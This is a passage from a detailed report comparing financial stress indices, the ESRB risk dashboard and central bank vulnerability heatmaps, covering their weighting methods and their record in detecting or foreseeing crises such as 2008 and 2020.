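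The OFR re-estimates the weights each day from the data available up to that day and leaves all earlier values unchanged, even when it changes the inputs. *The Transition to Alternative Reference Rates in the OFR Financial Stress Index* (2023) explains that all seven funding indicators depended on LIBOR or another rate that was being discontinued, so the OFR had to replace the whole group. The published series therefore shows what an official could have seen at the time. However, readings from 2010 and 2026 come from different inputs and weights, which makes close comparisons between them less exact.

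Because the index is a principal component, it is highest for a given overall distance of the indicators from their averages when they deviate in the proportions that have been typical in the past. The index will therefore be lower in a crisis with an unfamiliar pattern than in a familiar one of the same size.

The Cleveland index based its weights on credit flows rather than common movement. According to Chavleishvili and Kremer, the Cleveland Fed converted 11 daily indicators into ranks, as the CISS does, and averaged them with weights proportional to the quarterly flow of finance through each of four markets. The bank's *The Cleveland Financial Stress Index* (2012) also divided the readings into four grades and gave each an estimated probability of a systemic stress episode, from 1.9 per cent in the lowest grade to 53.3 per cent in the highest.

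In May 2016 the Cleveland Fed discovered errors in its calculations of the index, and after a review it discontinued the index. According to a notice it later attached to the 2012 article, the errors made the index overestimate stress in the real estate and securitisation markets. Neither market is among the four sectors the article lists, so the faulty parts were probably added later.

| Index | Inputs | Weights | Publication |
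|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 18 | Principal components | Weekly |
| Kansas City | 11 | Principal components | Monthly |
| Chicago | Up to 100 | Dynamic factor model | Weekly |
| OFR (Treasury) | 33 | One common factor, estimated again each day | Daily |
| Cleveland | 11 in 2012 | Flows of credit | Daily until May 2016 |

The St. Louis and Kansas City indices were still being updated in the second half of 2026. The data vendor Cbonds lists a value for 25 September on its page *St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index* and one for 31 August on its page *Kansas City Financial Stress Index*.

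### Stress and financial conditions

The Chicago index differs slightly from the other four because it measures financial conditions rather than stress. A financial conditions index summarises how easily firms, households and governments can finance themselves, to link finance to the wider economy. A stress index measures disruption in the financial system, whether or not it affects the wider economy. *The OFR Financial Stress Index* adds that stress indices consist almost entirely of market prices, while conditions indices also include quantities such as trading volumes and flows. Conditions can tighten with little or no stress. For example, when a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, but markets may continue to function normally.

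The two kinds of index share many inputs and usually move together, so large gaps between them are worth investigating. EconomicGreenfield's blog post *Chicago Fed National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* (2022), which uses figures from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, gives −1.24 for version 3 of the St. Louis index and −0.006 for the Chicago index for the week ending 30 September 2022. The first figure indicates unusually calm markets, and the second indicates average conditions. An adjusted Chicago index, which removes the part of financial conditions explained by the state of the economy, was slightly tighter than average at 0.08.

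Some of this gap could arise because the St. Louis index measures financial stress and the Chicago index measures financial conditions. Zero also represents an average over a different period in each index, since the Chicago data begin in 1971 and the St. Louis data in late 1993. But the choice of interest rate was probably the main cause. After the St. Louis Fed corrected that choice, the FRED Blog described stress in late 2022 as close to its historical level, which would put the St. Louis index near zero as well.

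The indices also routinely disagree in smaller ways. FRED's *St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index (STLFSI4)* shows a rise from −0.44 to −0.18 between 27 February and 27 March 2026, while ALFRED's *Kansas City Financial Stress Index (KCFSI)* shows a slight fall from −0.57 in February to −0.59 in March. An official who looked only at the direction of change would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two indices, although both showed below-average stress throughout.

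### Seven indices from the same data

Comparing published indices cannot isolate the effect of the method, because their inputs differ too. Chavleishvili and Kremer solved this problem by writing a general formula for stress indices and applying seven designs to the 15 inputs of the American CISS:

S = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

N is the number of indicators. E measures how extreme indicators i and j are, and C measures how closely they are connected. In the CISS, E is the product of the two ranks and C is their current correlation. If every C is 1, the index ranks days by stress in the same order as a simple average. Principal components and factor models take their weights from correlations over the whole sample, so the weights do not change between calm and crisis.

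A less common design, the turbulence index, uses the inverse of the correlation table to measure how unusual a combination of readings is. Two indicators that normally move together therefore add more to the index when they move apart.

Chavleishvili and Kremer plotted the results from January 1980 to May 2020. The simple average and the principal components index were almost identical, whether computed from ranks or z-scores. The estimated weights were close to equal, so no indicator was clearly more systemic than the others. The dynamic factor model gave a somewhat smoother line but otherwise differed little. The turbulence index stayed low most of the time and jumped in a few extreme episodes. The CISS separated systemic from more limited stress more sharply than the averages of ranks did.

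With these inputs, estimating fixed weights made almost no difference, but letting correlations vary did. The St. Louis index's switch from levels to changes had a much larger effect than either choice.

### Equal weights as a competitor

The American inputs in that comparison are all symptoms of stress and tend to rise together. In their 2021 paper, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a more varied set of nine variables, including credit growth, house prices and exchange rates, for 18 countries from 1995 to 2020. Only three of the 36 correlations between the variables were above 0.3 in absolute value. When variables move together so little, a factor model tends to follow a few of them and reflect little of the rest. The factor-model index for Germany drifted upwards although interest rates were falling, and the one for Italy showed no major tightening in the global financial crisis.

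Arrigoni and colleagues compared the factor model with averages that they weighted by judgement. In one of these averages, spreads and share volatility made up half the weight. In a statistical model of banking crises with 1,454 quarterly observations, a higher value of this average was associated with a higher probability of a crisis in the next quarter (coefficient 0.197, p = 0.002). The factor model's index had no detectable relationship with banking crises (−0.007, p = 0.944). For currency crises, there was no significant difference between the methods in formal tests.

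The result may overstate how well the simple method works, because anyone who chose weights in 2021 knew which measures had jumped in 2008. *Financial conditions around the world*, by Arrigoni, Bobasu and Venditti, largely removes this benefit of hindsight by giving all variables equal weights. It compares how well the equal-weight index, principal components and the factor model forecast the risk of a fall in industrial production. The equal-weight index did best in 10 of 19 cases (the 18 countries and the euro area), whereas chance alone would give each of the three methods about six. Neither the Chicago index nor the CISS forecast better than the simple average, although both are coincident indicators, which measure current conditions rather than predict future ones.

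Ten of 19 is a modest lead, and the countries are not independent tests, since the same global shocks hit most of them. Even so, the evidence puts the burden of proof on the more complex methods. Arrigoni and colleagues also emphasise that a simple average avoids a practical problem with estimated weights. Those weights reflect past crises, so an indicator that has never played a part in one can end up with a weight near zero, however plausible the danger. This objection would presumably be even stronger for an index of human influence, because there is no past episode of losing that influence to AI systems from which to estimate the weights.

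## What do the ESRB dashboard and central bank heatmaps show?

The ESRB risk dashboard presents 90 charts one after another without an overall score, so it does not need weights for its indicators. Heatmaps add a colour to each indicator. Some also average the scores behind the colours, which raises the problem of how to weight them.

### Ninety charts in eight sections

The ESRB publishes the dashboard quarterly and last reviewed its composition in the fourth quarter of 2019. The table shows how the ESRB arranged the June 2026 issue.

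| Section | Charts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interlinkages and composite measures | 14 | The CISS; bank credit by receiving sector; investment funds' holdings of shares |
| Macro risk | 13 | Credit-to-GDP gap; unemployment; household debt relative to income |
| Credit risk | 16 | Growth of loans to households; changes in banks' credit standards; over- or undervaluation of homes |
| Funding and liquidity | 9 | Spread on loans between banks; loans relative to deposits; banks' funding from central banks |
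| Market risk | 6 | Share prices relative to earnings; volatility of exchange rates |
| Profitability and solvency | 15 | Banks' return on equity; bad loans; insurers' solvency ratio |
| Structural risk | 8 | Size of the banking sector relative to GDP; growth of investment funds |
| Central counterparties | 9 | Funds to cover a member's default; collateral; concentration |

The dashboard's first chart is the CISS, followed by an estimate of the probability that several defaults happen at once. These are its only composite measures. Most of the other charts in the first section show which sectors lend to, deposit with or invest in which others, so a reader can trace how trouble might spread.

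The last section covers central counterparties, firms that step between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and guarantee both sides. It includes 20 of them. Seven are from outside the EU, and are included because EU firms also use foreign counterparties heavily. The figures come from the counterparties' own disclosures. The ESRB has not verified them and warns that they may contain errors.

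For most bank and insurance ratios, the dashboard shows the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of firms. In a sample of 100 banks, this range leaves out the 25 weakest. Ten of those could move closer to insolvency without changing either end of the range, although a crisis may well start with them. The dashboard probably uses this format partly because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the ESRB, allows it to disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual institutions.

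### The law, the disclaimer and the missing colours

Article 3 of the same regulation requires the ESRB to work with the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to develop a "risk dashboard", a shared set of numerical and qualitative indicators of systemic risk. The article lists prioritising risks and issuing warnings as separate tasks, so the dashboard is not meant to do either by itself.

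The disclaimer on the cover is more cautious than the law. It describes the dashboard as "not an early-warning system" and bans "any mechanical form of inference". The ESRB was already using the first description in June 2013, according to CMS's *ESRB*, a law firm's notice about that month's issue.

A mechanical inference would be a rule such as "warn whenever the credit-to-GDP gap exceeds 5 points". The gap is the ratio of private credit to national output, minus the ratio's long-run trend. Suppose credit is 150, output is 100 and the ratio is on its trend of 150 per cent. If a recession then reduces output to 94, the ratio rises to almost 160 per cent with no new lending, and the rule triggers a false warning of a lending boom. An economist who checked the chart of loan growth in the credit-risk section would quickly see the mistake.

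Many of the charts also have no clear bad direction. Rapid lending growth can mean a boom or a healthy recovery, and slow growth can mean caution or a credit squeeze. A rule would have to settle such questions in advance for every country and year. The ESRB leaves them to the reader, which makes the dashboard hard for non-experts to use.

Article 16 of the regulation also requires the ESRB to "elaborate a colour-coded system corresponding to situations of different risk levels". The board's warnings and recommendations were meant to state, where appropriate, which category a risk belonged to. The European Union amended the regulation in 2019 and 2025, but both provisions are still in the consolidated version of 10 November 2025.

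The ESRB sorts the dashboard's charts by subject and does not assign them risk levels. The closest equivalent to the scale in Article 16 is the colour coding of the main risks in the ESRB's annual report, which does not cover the dashboard's indicators.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the ESRB's partner authorities, did grade its risks in an update published on 2 April, early in the coronavirus pandemic. According to PostTrade 360's *ESMA flashes red*, ESMA rated securities markets, market infrastructure and asset management red ("very high risk") and consumers orange ("high risk"). It also rated liquidity and market risk red, and contagion, credit and operational risk orange with a worsening outlook. Readers could see at once which risks ESMA considered most serious, which they could not learn from 90 ungraded charts.

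### From a number to a colour

A heatmap's colours can also come from a formula. In *The OFR Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor*, McLaughlin, Minson and colleagues (2018) explain each step in calculating the colours of the OFR's heatmap, including the options they rejected.

The OFR began with more than 200 candidate indicators and kept 58. Each had to measure a vulnerability relevant to the United States, vary over time, and have data from at least the 2001 recession onward, so that it covered two downturns. The OFR excluded indicators with trends or breaks that something other than the vulnerability might have caused. If several candidates measured the same vulnerability, it chose the one that gave the earliest signal.

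These rules exclude some serious risks. They left out hedge-fund leverage for lack of data, and many operational risks because those need a qualitative assessment. They also left out the danger of a run on money market funds, because it is a structural feature that hardly changes from year to year and so has no history of high and low readings for comparison.

The next step is to decide which direction is dangerous. For core inflation, the OFR used the distance from 2 per cent in either direction. In the second quarter of 2017, the indicator went from light green to dark yellow because inflation had fallen. The colour change did not show how serious the fall was. The OFR looked into it and found that expectations of future inflation were still close to 2 per cent, though it warned that low inflation with full employment could lead to sudden shifts.

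The OFR then ranked each quarterly value within the indicator's own history, as the CISS does, and split the percentiles into six equal groups, colored from green for the lowest to red for the highest.

In a hypothetical country, household debt as a percentage of income was 132, 138, 141, 136, 128, 120, 112, 108, 110, 113, 117 and 121 in twelve successive years. It rose during a boom, fell for five years, and is now rising again. The latest value, 121, is the seventh lowest of the twelve, which puts it at the 58th percentile (7/12), in the fourth group, dark yellow.

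The colour depends heavily on the reference period:

| Reference period | Values no higher than 121 | Percentile | Colour group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–12 | 7 of 12 | 58 | 4 of 6 (dark yellow) |
| Years 7–12 | 6 of 6 | 100 | 6 of 6 (red) |
| Years 1–18, with debt above 121 in every added year | 7 of 18 | 39 | 3 of 6 |

If the analyst drops the first six years because banking has changed since then, the same debt turns red. If she waits six more years while debt keeps rising, the colour for year 12 becomes cooler in retrospect, even though that year turns out to have been early in another boom.

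Both problems affect the real heatmap. McLaughlin and colleagues used no data from before 1990 because the American financial system was too different then, but they concede that the choice of year is a matter of judgement. They also scored every past quarter against the whole history to the present. This made colours comparable across years and let them include series with short histories, but the colour for late 2008 is not the one an official would have seen at the time.

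Because the groups are equal in size, every indicator is red for one sixth of its history and green for another sixth. These shares would be the same for a financial system that had been safe for thirty years and one that had been fragile throughout. McLaughlin and colleagues wanted this variation because a map that was always red or orange would be a poor warning system. The colours show how unusual an indicator is for that country and period, so danger has to be judged separately.

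In the final step, the OFR averaged the percentiles within each of six categories, ranked the averages against their own history, and coloured them in the same way. McLaughlin and colleagues also tried adding one standard deviation to the average, so that a few extreme indicators would stand out. This gave earlier signals before the 2007–09 crisis, but it could make a category look safer when all its indicators were elevated than when only half were. If every indicator is at 0.9, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is zero, so the score is 0.9. If half are at 1.0 and half at 0.5, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the score is 1.0. They chose the plain average and accepted that it dilutes the signal from a single extreme indicator.

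In hindsight, the OFR's map showed risk building three to five years before the crisis in key indicators of property valuations, mortgage credit, bank capital and bank liquidity. But important measures of funding risk, trading liquidity and contagion between institutions gave no signal until stress had arrived, when there was little or no time to act.

### The Federal Reserve's "Mapping Heat"

Aikman and colleagues made the fullest attempt to turn a heatmap into a measure of how strongly the financial system would amplify a shock, without predicting when one would arrive. Earlier researchers had used regressions to look for predictors of crises, and each study had found a different one, such as thin bank capital, heavy borrowing from banks or short-term funding. All are plausible, but there have been too few crises for a regression to establish them all. Aikman and colleagues therefore collected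 44 indicators from public data and sorted them by economic reasoning. The 2017 journal version uses 46.

| Category | Components (number of indicators) |
|---|---|
| Risk appetite and asset valuations | Housing (3), commercial property (2), business credit (4), shares (2), volatility (2) |
| Borrowing and saving outside finance | Businesses (5), consumer credit (4), mortgages (5), net saving (2) |
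| Financial sector | Bank leverage (3), leverage of other institutions (3), maturity mismatch (3), short-term funding (3), size and concentration (3) |

Maturity mismatch means funding long-term loans with money that lenders can withdraw soon. Narrow bond spreads count as a vulnerability in the heatmap, as they do in the Federal Reserve's reports, and so does low volatility. The risk-appetite category therefore tends to show the most vulnerability when a stress index is lowest. Its correlation with an established financial stress index was −0.69, and the correlation was −0.87 for the average of its share, volatility and corporate-debt components.

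Aikman and colleagues standardised each indicator by subtracting its average since 1990, or its ten-year moving average if the series had a trend, and dividing by the standard deviation. They averaged the results within each of the 14 components. They then estimated a smooth distribution of each component's past values and replaced every value with the share of that distribution below it, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The colours run continuously from blue at 0 through green and yellow to red at 1. The overall index is the average of the 14 scores, rescaled in the same way.

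Averaging by component prevents areas with plentiful data from dominating. Each component has a weight of one fourteenth before the rescaling, so each of the two share indicators counts for about 3.6 per cent and each of the five mortgage indicators for about 1.4 per cent. Equal weights are still a judgement about how important each component is, even if nobody estimated them.

Subtracting a moving average can hide a steady rise. If household debt rises by 3 percentage points of income every year, it is always 13.5 points above its ten-year average. Because this gap never changes, the heatmap gives no warning, however high the debt becomes. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly treats trends as benign. This suggests that a heatmap of human influence that removed trends in this way could miss a slow, regular decline.

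**Four ways to combine the components.** No theory specifies how property prices, household debt and bank leverage interact, so Aikman and colleagues compared several averages that follow one general formula:

V = (Σₖ wₖVₖʳ)^(1/r)

Vₖ is the score of component k and wₖ its weight. With equal weights, r = 1 gives the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which is high only if most components are high. With r = 2, it gives the root mean square, which a few very high components can raise. The following example has 14 components:

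| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seven at 0.9, seven at 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

An analyst who thinks vulnerabilities are dangerous mainly in combination would prefer the geometric mean, while one who thinks a few extremes are enough to cause a crisis would prefer the root mean square. The fourth method took its weights from principal components analysis.

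With the US data, all four methods gave roughly similar histories, although the root mean square rose noticeably in 2014, when several measures of risk appetite were high and most other components were not. The principal-component weights were close to equal over the full sample but quite different when Aikman and colleagues used only data up to 2006. They chose the ordinary average.

In the late 1990s, the heatmap showed share valuations in deep red, while other components ranged from blue to orange. By mid-2004, nearly every component except share valuations and business borrowing was orange or red, or clearly heading there. Leverage and short-term funding continued to worsen until well into 2007, and the overall index was close to its maximum in 2006 and 2007. Bank leverage was less alarming than hindsight might suggest. In late 2006, it had been rising for several years but was still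 not very high by historical standards.

Risk appetite collapsed from the third quarter of 2007, and the financial-sector components followed in late 2008. By then the overall index had reached its lowest level so far, in the middle of the worst crisis since the 1930s. It fell because it measures vulnerabilities such as overvaluation and excess borrowing, which falling prices and shrinking credit remove. In their summary, Aikman and colleagues admit that "low systemic vulnerability" is probably not the best phrase for a policymaker to use at such a time.

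At the end of 2014, overall vulnerability was low again, though it was elevated in a few areas, mainly corporate credit and commercial property. Leverage and short-term funding were near their lowest levels since 1990. The map compares current levels with past ones, so a record low for bank leverage does not establish that banks have enough capital. The map also omits leverage through derivatives and stable structural weaknesses such as the run risk of money market funds.

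Risk appetite tended to lead the overall index by three to five quarters, while the financial sector lagged the index by a few quarters. Aikman and colleagues checked this order using Granger causality, a test of whether the past values of one series improve forecasts of another. Past risk appetite improved forecasts for both borrowing outside finance (p < 0.01) and the financial sector (p = 0.01).

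They suggest that investors become bolder first, then households and firms borrow against rising prices, and then lenders stretch their balance sheets to meet the demand. The evidence for the middle step is weak. Aikman and colleagues report that borrowing outside the financial sector also helps to predict vulnerability within it, but the p-value in their results is 0.32, which does not support this. The data also cover only 25 years, which includes very few credit cycles, and they accept that the order may be specific to that period.

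The Basel III rules for banks use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up in good times. The gap began to rise only in 2005 and peaked in early 2009, after the crisis had broken out. The overall index led the gap by about two years. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a gap about 1.2 percentage points higher some six years later.

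Whether the index helps forecast the gap depends on the test. When both series are calculated from the full sample, the evidence is strong in a model containing only the two of them (p < 0.01) and weaker once economic growth is added (p = 0.06). When Aikman and colleagues calculated both series only from earlier data, the p-values were 0.01 and 0.58. The index did better at forecasting the level of credit, where it remained significant with most of the added controls even in this stricter test. The charts clearly show the index leading the credit gap, but it is less certain how useful that lead would have been to an official at the time.

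Aikman and colleagues also reconstructed what the index would have shown at earlier dates. The version for late 2005 was at a record high, as one would hope. But nearly every version also showed very high vulnerability from mid-1997 to 2000. That period included the Asian and Russian crises, the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management and the bubble in internet shares, none of which damaged the American economy as the 2008 crisis did. They write that it is not obvious whether these earlier high readings count as a flaw.

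The reconstruction also makes the method look better than a real-time test would have. Some of the data had since been revised, and Aikman and colleagues chose the indicators after the crisis. One indicator measures "piggyback" mortgages, which are second loans that borrowers take out together with the first. These loans proved fragile in 2008, but an analyst in 2002 might not have thought to include them.

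### Other official displays

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has the best-known global display. According to Aikman and colleagues, the IMF combined 33 indicators into six composites and plotted them on a radar chart, with one spoke for each composite and a line connecting the readings. Radar charts are easy to grasp but can mislead, because the enclosed area quadruples when every reading doubles and also depends on the order of the spokes. Aikman and colleagues used radar charts only to compare a few dates and preferred ribbons of colour for long histories.

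The IMF also relied more on its staff, who started from the data and then adjusted the positions. McLaughlin and colleagues quote the IMF's statement that the final choice represents "the best judgment of IMF staff". The OFR and Federal Reserve heatmaps follow the data even if staff disagree with the result. Staff who use judgement can account for something new, such as a change in regulation that makes an old ratio less worrying, but a formula makes it harder for an institution to tone down an unwelcome result.

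In 2014 the Bank of England published a table of 25 indicators for the countercyclical capital buffer and another of 22 for capital requirements on particular sectors. The tables listed reference values next to the current ones, without colours or a radar chart. Readers could see how far each indicator was from normal, and nobody had to choose a threshold for marking it red.

| Display | Indicators | Who or what grades them | Status |
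|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB dashboard | 90 charts | Nobody | Quarterly |
| Federal Reserve heatmap | 44 in 2015 | Formula | Regular internal updates in 2018, not public |
| OFR heatmap | 58 | Formula | Ended after the last quarter of 2019 |
| IMF stability map | 33 in 2010 | Data and staff judgement | In use in 2018 |
| Bank of England tables | 25 and 22 | Nobody; reference values only | Published in 2014 |

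### Is it better not to aggregate?

The two alarms in the reconstructed Federal Reserve index are the best argument for keeping indicators apart. The index was very high around 2000 and again in 2005, but the ribbons for the two episodes were quite different. In the first, the heat was strongest in share valuations, while household borrowing was muted and financial institutions had much less leverage than they would a few years later. In the second, it was strongest in property, mortgages and the funding of lenders. Aikman and colleagues point out that studies of financial instability give share prices little importance on their own. An official with the ribbons, unlike one with only the index, could have distinguished a bubble that would mainly hurt shareholders from one that could bring down banks.

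The remedies also differ, since tighter limits on mortgage lending do nothing about overpriced technology shares. McLaughlin and colleagues advise users to always read a category's colour alongside the indicators behind it, which implies that an average is not enough to act on.

Showing indicators separately produces many warnings at once. With six equal colour groups, about ten of the OFR's 58 indicators are red in an average quarter, and another ten are orange, whatever the state of the financial system. The map does not rank these warnings, so people can always find red cells to justify raising an alarm or green ones to justify doing nothing. Plain charts are no easier to read. When Aikman and colleagues plotted their 14 components as lines, they got "a tangled mess".

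As a compromise, Aikman and colleagues counted the hot components in a simulated rule for the countercyclical capital buffer. The buffer starts at 0.5 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets when three of the 14 components exceed their 80th percentile, and rises by half a point for each further component, up to 2.5 per cent for seven or more. Unlike an average, a count does not let a cool component cancel a hot one, and anyone can see which components triggered the buffer. But the threshold of three is low, because each component is above its 80th percentile a fifth of the time, so the average count is 2.8 even if nothing is wrong.

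They compared this with a rule that uses the overall index and raises the buffer linearly as the index climbs from its 65th to its 85th percentile. Both rules would have switched on in the second quarter of 2003 and reached the maximum by the end of 2004. The index rule would have released the whole buffer by the second quarter of 2008, before Lehman failed, while the counting rule would have kept part of it until early 2009.

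## How well do stress indices and vulnerability indicators detect or foresee crises?

The Federal Reserve's reconstructed heatmap already showed high vulnerability in 2004. The CISS first reached an extreme level in August 2007, when BNP Paribas froze three funds. The heatmap measures vulnerability and the CISS measures stress, so neither date is in itself a failure. A good stress index is high when markets are in serious trouble and low otherwise. A good early-warning indicator rises early enough before a crisis for officials to act, and rises less often when no crisis follows.

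### The CISS against known episodes

Holló and colleagues match the peaks of the CISS between 1987 and 2011 to well-known events: the share crash of October 1987, the currency crisis that drove the pound and the lira out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992, the Russian default and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, the fall in technology shares from 2000, and the attacks of September 2001. Most of these peaks faded quickly, although the technology slump kept the index fairly high for about two years. The largest jump came in September 2008, and the index reached its maximum that November.

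Holló and colleagues conclude from this match that the index gave no false alarms. They find missed crises harder to judge. The index hardly moved during the bond market slump and Mexican currency crisis of 1994 or the Asian crisis of 1997. They classify all three as trouble in particular markets or other parts of the world. That is fair for an index of euro area stress, but it makes a lenient check more lenient, because any crisis can be called local if the index stays low.

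### The level at which stress hurts the economy

A stricter test is whether high readings coincide with economic damage, and at what index level the damage begins. Many researchers call stress severe when an index is one or more standard deviations above its average. Holló and colleagues reject this rule because each new crisis shifts the average and the standard deviation, and the choice between one standard deviation and two is arbitrary. They instead used industrial production to estimate the level at which damage begins.

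Their model is a vector autoregression with two sets of coefficients, one for high stress and one for low stress. It uses monthly data from January 1987 to June 2011:

xₜ = a + B₁xₜ₋₁ + B₂xₜ₋₂ + eₜ, if CISSₜ₋₂ ≥ τ

xₜ = c + D₁xₜ₋₁ + D₂xₜ₋₂ + eₜ, if CISSₜ₋₂ < τ

Here x contains the CISS and the annual growth of industrial production, e is the part the model does not explain, and τ is the threshold. For each of many candidate values of τ, the method sorts the months into two groups according to the CISS two months earlier, estimates each equation on its own group, and measures how well the two equations together fit the data. It keeps the value with the best fit, which was 0.3233.

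Below the threshold, a surprise rise in the CISS has no significant effect on production at any horizon. Above it, a rise of 0.06, a typical surprise during high stress, lowers annual output growth by about 2.7 percentage points after four months, and the effect takes about a year to fade. An unexpected fall in production also raises financial stress, but only above the threshold, so a downturn and a market panic can then make each other worse.

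The threshold is uncertain, even though it is reported to four decimal places. When Holló and colleagues sorted the months by the previous month's CISS, the best threshold was 0.2960. A separate test that used only the equation for production gave 0.2957 and 0.2747. A reading of 0.30 is therefore close to the threshold by any of these estimates, but nobody can tell whether it is above or below. The 2.7 points are probably an upper bound, because the model assumes that stress can affect production within the same month but not the reverse.

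A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only one crisis on the scale of 2008. Holló and colleagues warn that the last four years of data clearly dominate the results, so they may be little help in predicting the course of another crisis. Although the sample covers twenty-four years of monthly data, the estimate for high stress mostly measures what happened to European industry around the Lehman failure.

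The United States shows a similar pattern. Chavleishvili and Kremer plotted monthly averages of the daily CISS against economic growth two months later, using data from 1980 to March 2020. The points look random below their threshold of 0.123, but above it higher stress tends to go with lower growth. In their 2025 article, they add that every American recession in the sample coincided with high stress, but that high stress also occurred without a recession. Treating each crossing of the threshold as a sign of recession would have caught every recession and raised several false alarms.

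### Why 2008 and 2020 look different

High stress can coincide with a recession without causing it. To distinguish coincidence from causation, Chavleishvili and Kremer estimated a linear model on euro area data from October 1998 to February 2020. The model includes the CISS, annual GDP growth and the Purchasing Managers' Index, a monthly survey of more than 5,000 companies about their sales, orders and staff. The survey reflects bad news about the economy within weeks, long before GDP figures appear.

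They then fed the stress surprises from September 2008 onwards into the model and set all other surprises to zero. The CISS had risen by 0.18 more than predicted in September, three times the usual surprise, and by 0.33 more in October, five times the usual surprise. By April 2009, GDP was almost 6 per cent lower than a year earlier. The stress surprises alone account for 3.2 percentage points of that fall, and the survey surprises for another 1.2.

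The same exercise gave a very different result for the pandemic. In March 2020 the CISS rose by 0.48 more than predicted, the largest surprise on record, but in April it was 0.15 lower than predicted. Together these surprises imply growth about 2 points below the forecast without them. The survey fell so far in March that the surprise was more than 20 times the usual size, and the survey data alone led to a forecast that GDP would be 9.5 per cent lower by November. With both sets of surprises, the forecast was about −11 per cent. Chavleishvili and Kremer conclude that 2008 was a financial crisis that dragged down the economy, whereas 2020 was an economic shock that disturbed the financial system only temporarily.

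The contrast is more reliable than the numbers, which depend on whether the model assumes that the CISS or the survey moves first within a month. If the survey moves first, the March 2020 stress surprise shrinks from 0.48 to 0.13, so finance matters even less in the pandemic, and the two causes contribute more equally to the slump of 2008–09. Over a one-year horizon, stress surprises explain 36 per cent of the errors in forecasting GDP growth under one assumption and 18 per cent under the other. The model's result for 2020 is also a forecast made that spring, before the GDP figures existed, and not an explanation of the eventual fall.

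Chavleishvili and Kremer also estimated a quantile version, since stress may do the most damage when the economy is already weak. A rise of 0.18 in the CISS lowers annual GDP growth by at most 1.1 points at one end of the range of outcomes, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the other end. In their discussion they assign the largest effect to the 90th percentile of growth, which would mean the good years, but in their introduction they assign it to the worst states of the economy. The introduction is almost certainly right, since it agrees with their forecasts. Given only the two stress surprises of spring 2020, their average forecast was a mild contraction, but with a 5 per cent chance of growth at −3 per cent or lower.

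The 2025 article reports that the CISS consistently outperformed other financial indicators as a guide to such bad outcomes in the lower part of the growth distribution. It also reports that the CISS could "nowcast" the risk, meaning estimate it for the current period before official statistics come out. Arrigoni, Bobasu and Venditti, however, found that a simple average forecast the risk to industrial production at least as well. The two studies use different countries, competing indicators and measures of output. Both support using a stress index to judge the next few months, but not to look years ahead.

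### "Too low before a crisis, too high after"

Danielsson made the best-known case against the CISS in a 2017 blog post. The index stood at 0.0818 in June 2007, and its lowest readings came in the five years before the crisis, when banks and investors were making the decisions that led to it. It reached 0.7091 in September 2008 and 0.8391 in December, after the worst was over in Danielsson's view. Danielsson argues that the risk of a crisis, like the risk of a dam bursting, is greatest before it happens.

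Holló and colleagues had in effect answered this five years earlier by describing systemic stress as an "ex post" measure of systemic risk, meaning risk that has already materialised. The CISS therefore measures stress that is already under way, not the vulnerabilities that precede it. Danielsson knows that its designers do not intend it as a predictor, and asks what it is for. Newspapers react to the same market prices at about the same time, so officials could learn just as quickly from the front pages that a crisis had begun.

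Readers cannot tell from a newspaper, however, whether this month is worse than October 1998 or whether strain in one market has spread to the other four. The worst was also not clearly over in December 2008. Annual GDP growth in the euro area kept falling until the following April, so a high reading in December correctly described an economy that was about to get much worse.

Danielsson's post places the start of the crisis in June 2007, when some hedge funds ran into difficulty and the British bank Northern Rock could no longer sell its mortgages. If that is right, the CISS was about two months late even as a coincident indicator, which is a sharper criticism, though the post does not develop it. The delay follows from the index's design, because the CISS discounts narrow trouble and the trouble was still limited to a few funds and one mortgage lender.

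Danielsson also objects to false precision. On the day after Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, the index stood at 0.3198, up from 0.1844 a week earlier. Danielsson points out that without a margin of error, nobody can tell whether such a rise means anything. If the standard error were 0.3, even the difference between that day and December 2008 would be insignificant. The reading after the vote was only 0.0035 below the threshold of 0.3233, so even a small error could have put it on the wrong side. The bootstrap that Chavleishvili and Kremer later added to the daily index partly answers this criticism, because it tests whether a reading is higher than in normal times, but it does not provide a margin of error for the difference between two high readings.

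### Was stress at a record low in February 2020?

The original St. Louis index was very low as the coronavirus was spreading in February 2020. The St. Louis Fed reports −1.604 for the week ending 14 February and −1.596 a week later. The index is often cited as an example of a stress measure that was at its lowest just before a crisis, but February was not a record low as a month, since its average of −1.483 was slightly above January's −1.491.

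The index then rose to −1.215 at the end of February, −0.942 a week later and −0.070 on 13 March. This was a large change, but the index still indicated less stress than average. A week later it was still just below zero, while version 2 showed stress that the FRED Blog compares with the worst turmoil of 2008–09.

A stress index could not have foreseen a pandemic, so a low reading in mid-February was not an error. But the below-average reading in the third week of March missed stress that was already present, an error that version 2 corrected. A better stress index can fix such detection errors, but it cannot give advance notice. For that, officials need a measure of vulnerability, and even a perfect one would have shown only how much damage a shock could do.

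### The credit-to-GDP gap

The credit-to-GDP gap is the most widely used early-warning indicator, mainly because it is simple and most countries have the data. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk*, a research note that quotes an ECB study at length, reports that several studies have found the gap to be a good signal of systemic banking crises.

The trend from which the gap is measured comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which chooses a smooth line τ through the observed credit ratios y by minimising

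Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalises the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ makes the trend smoother. Supervisors calculate the gap recursively, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

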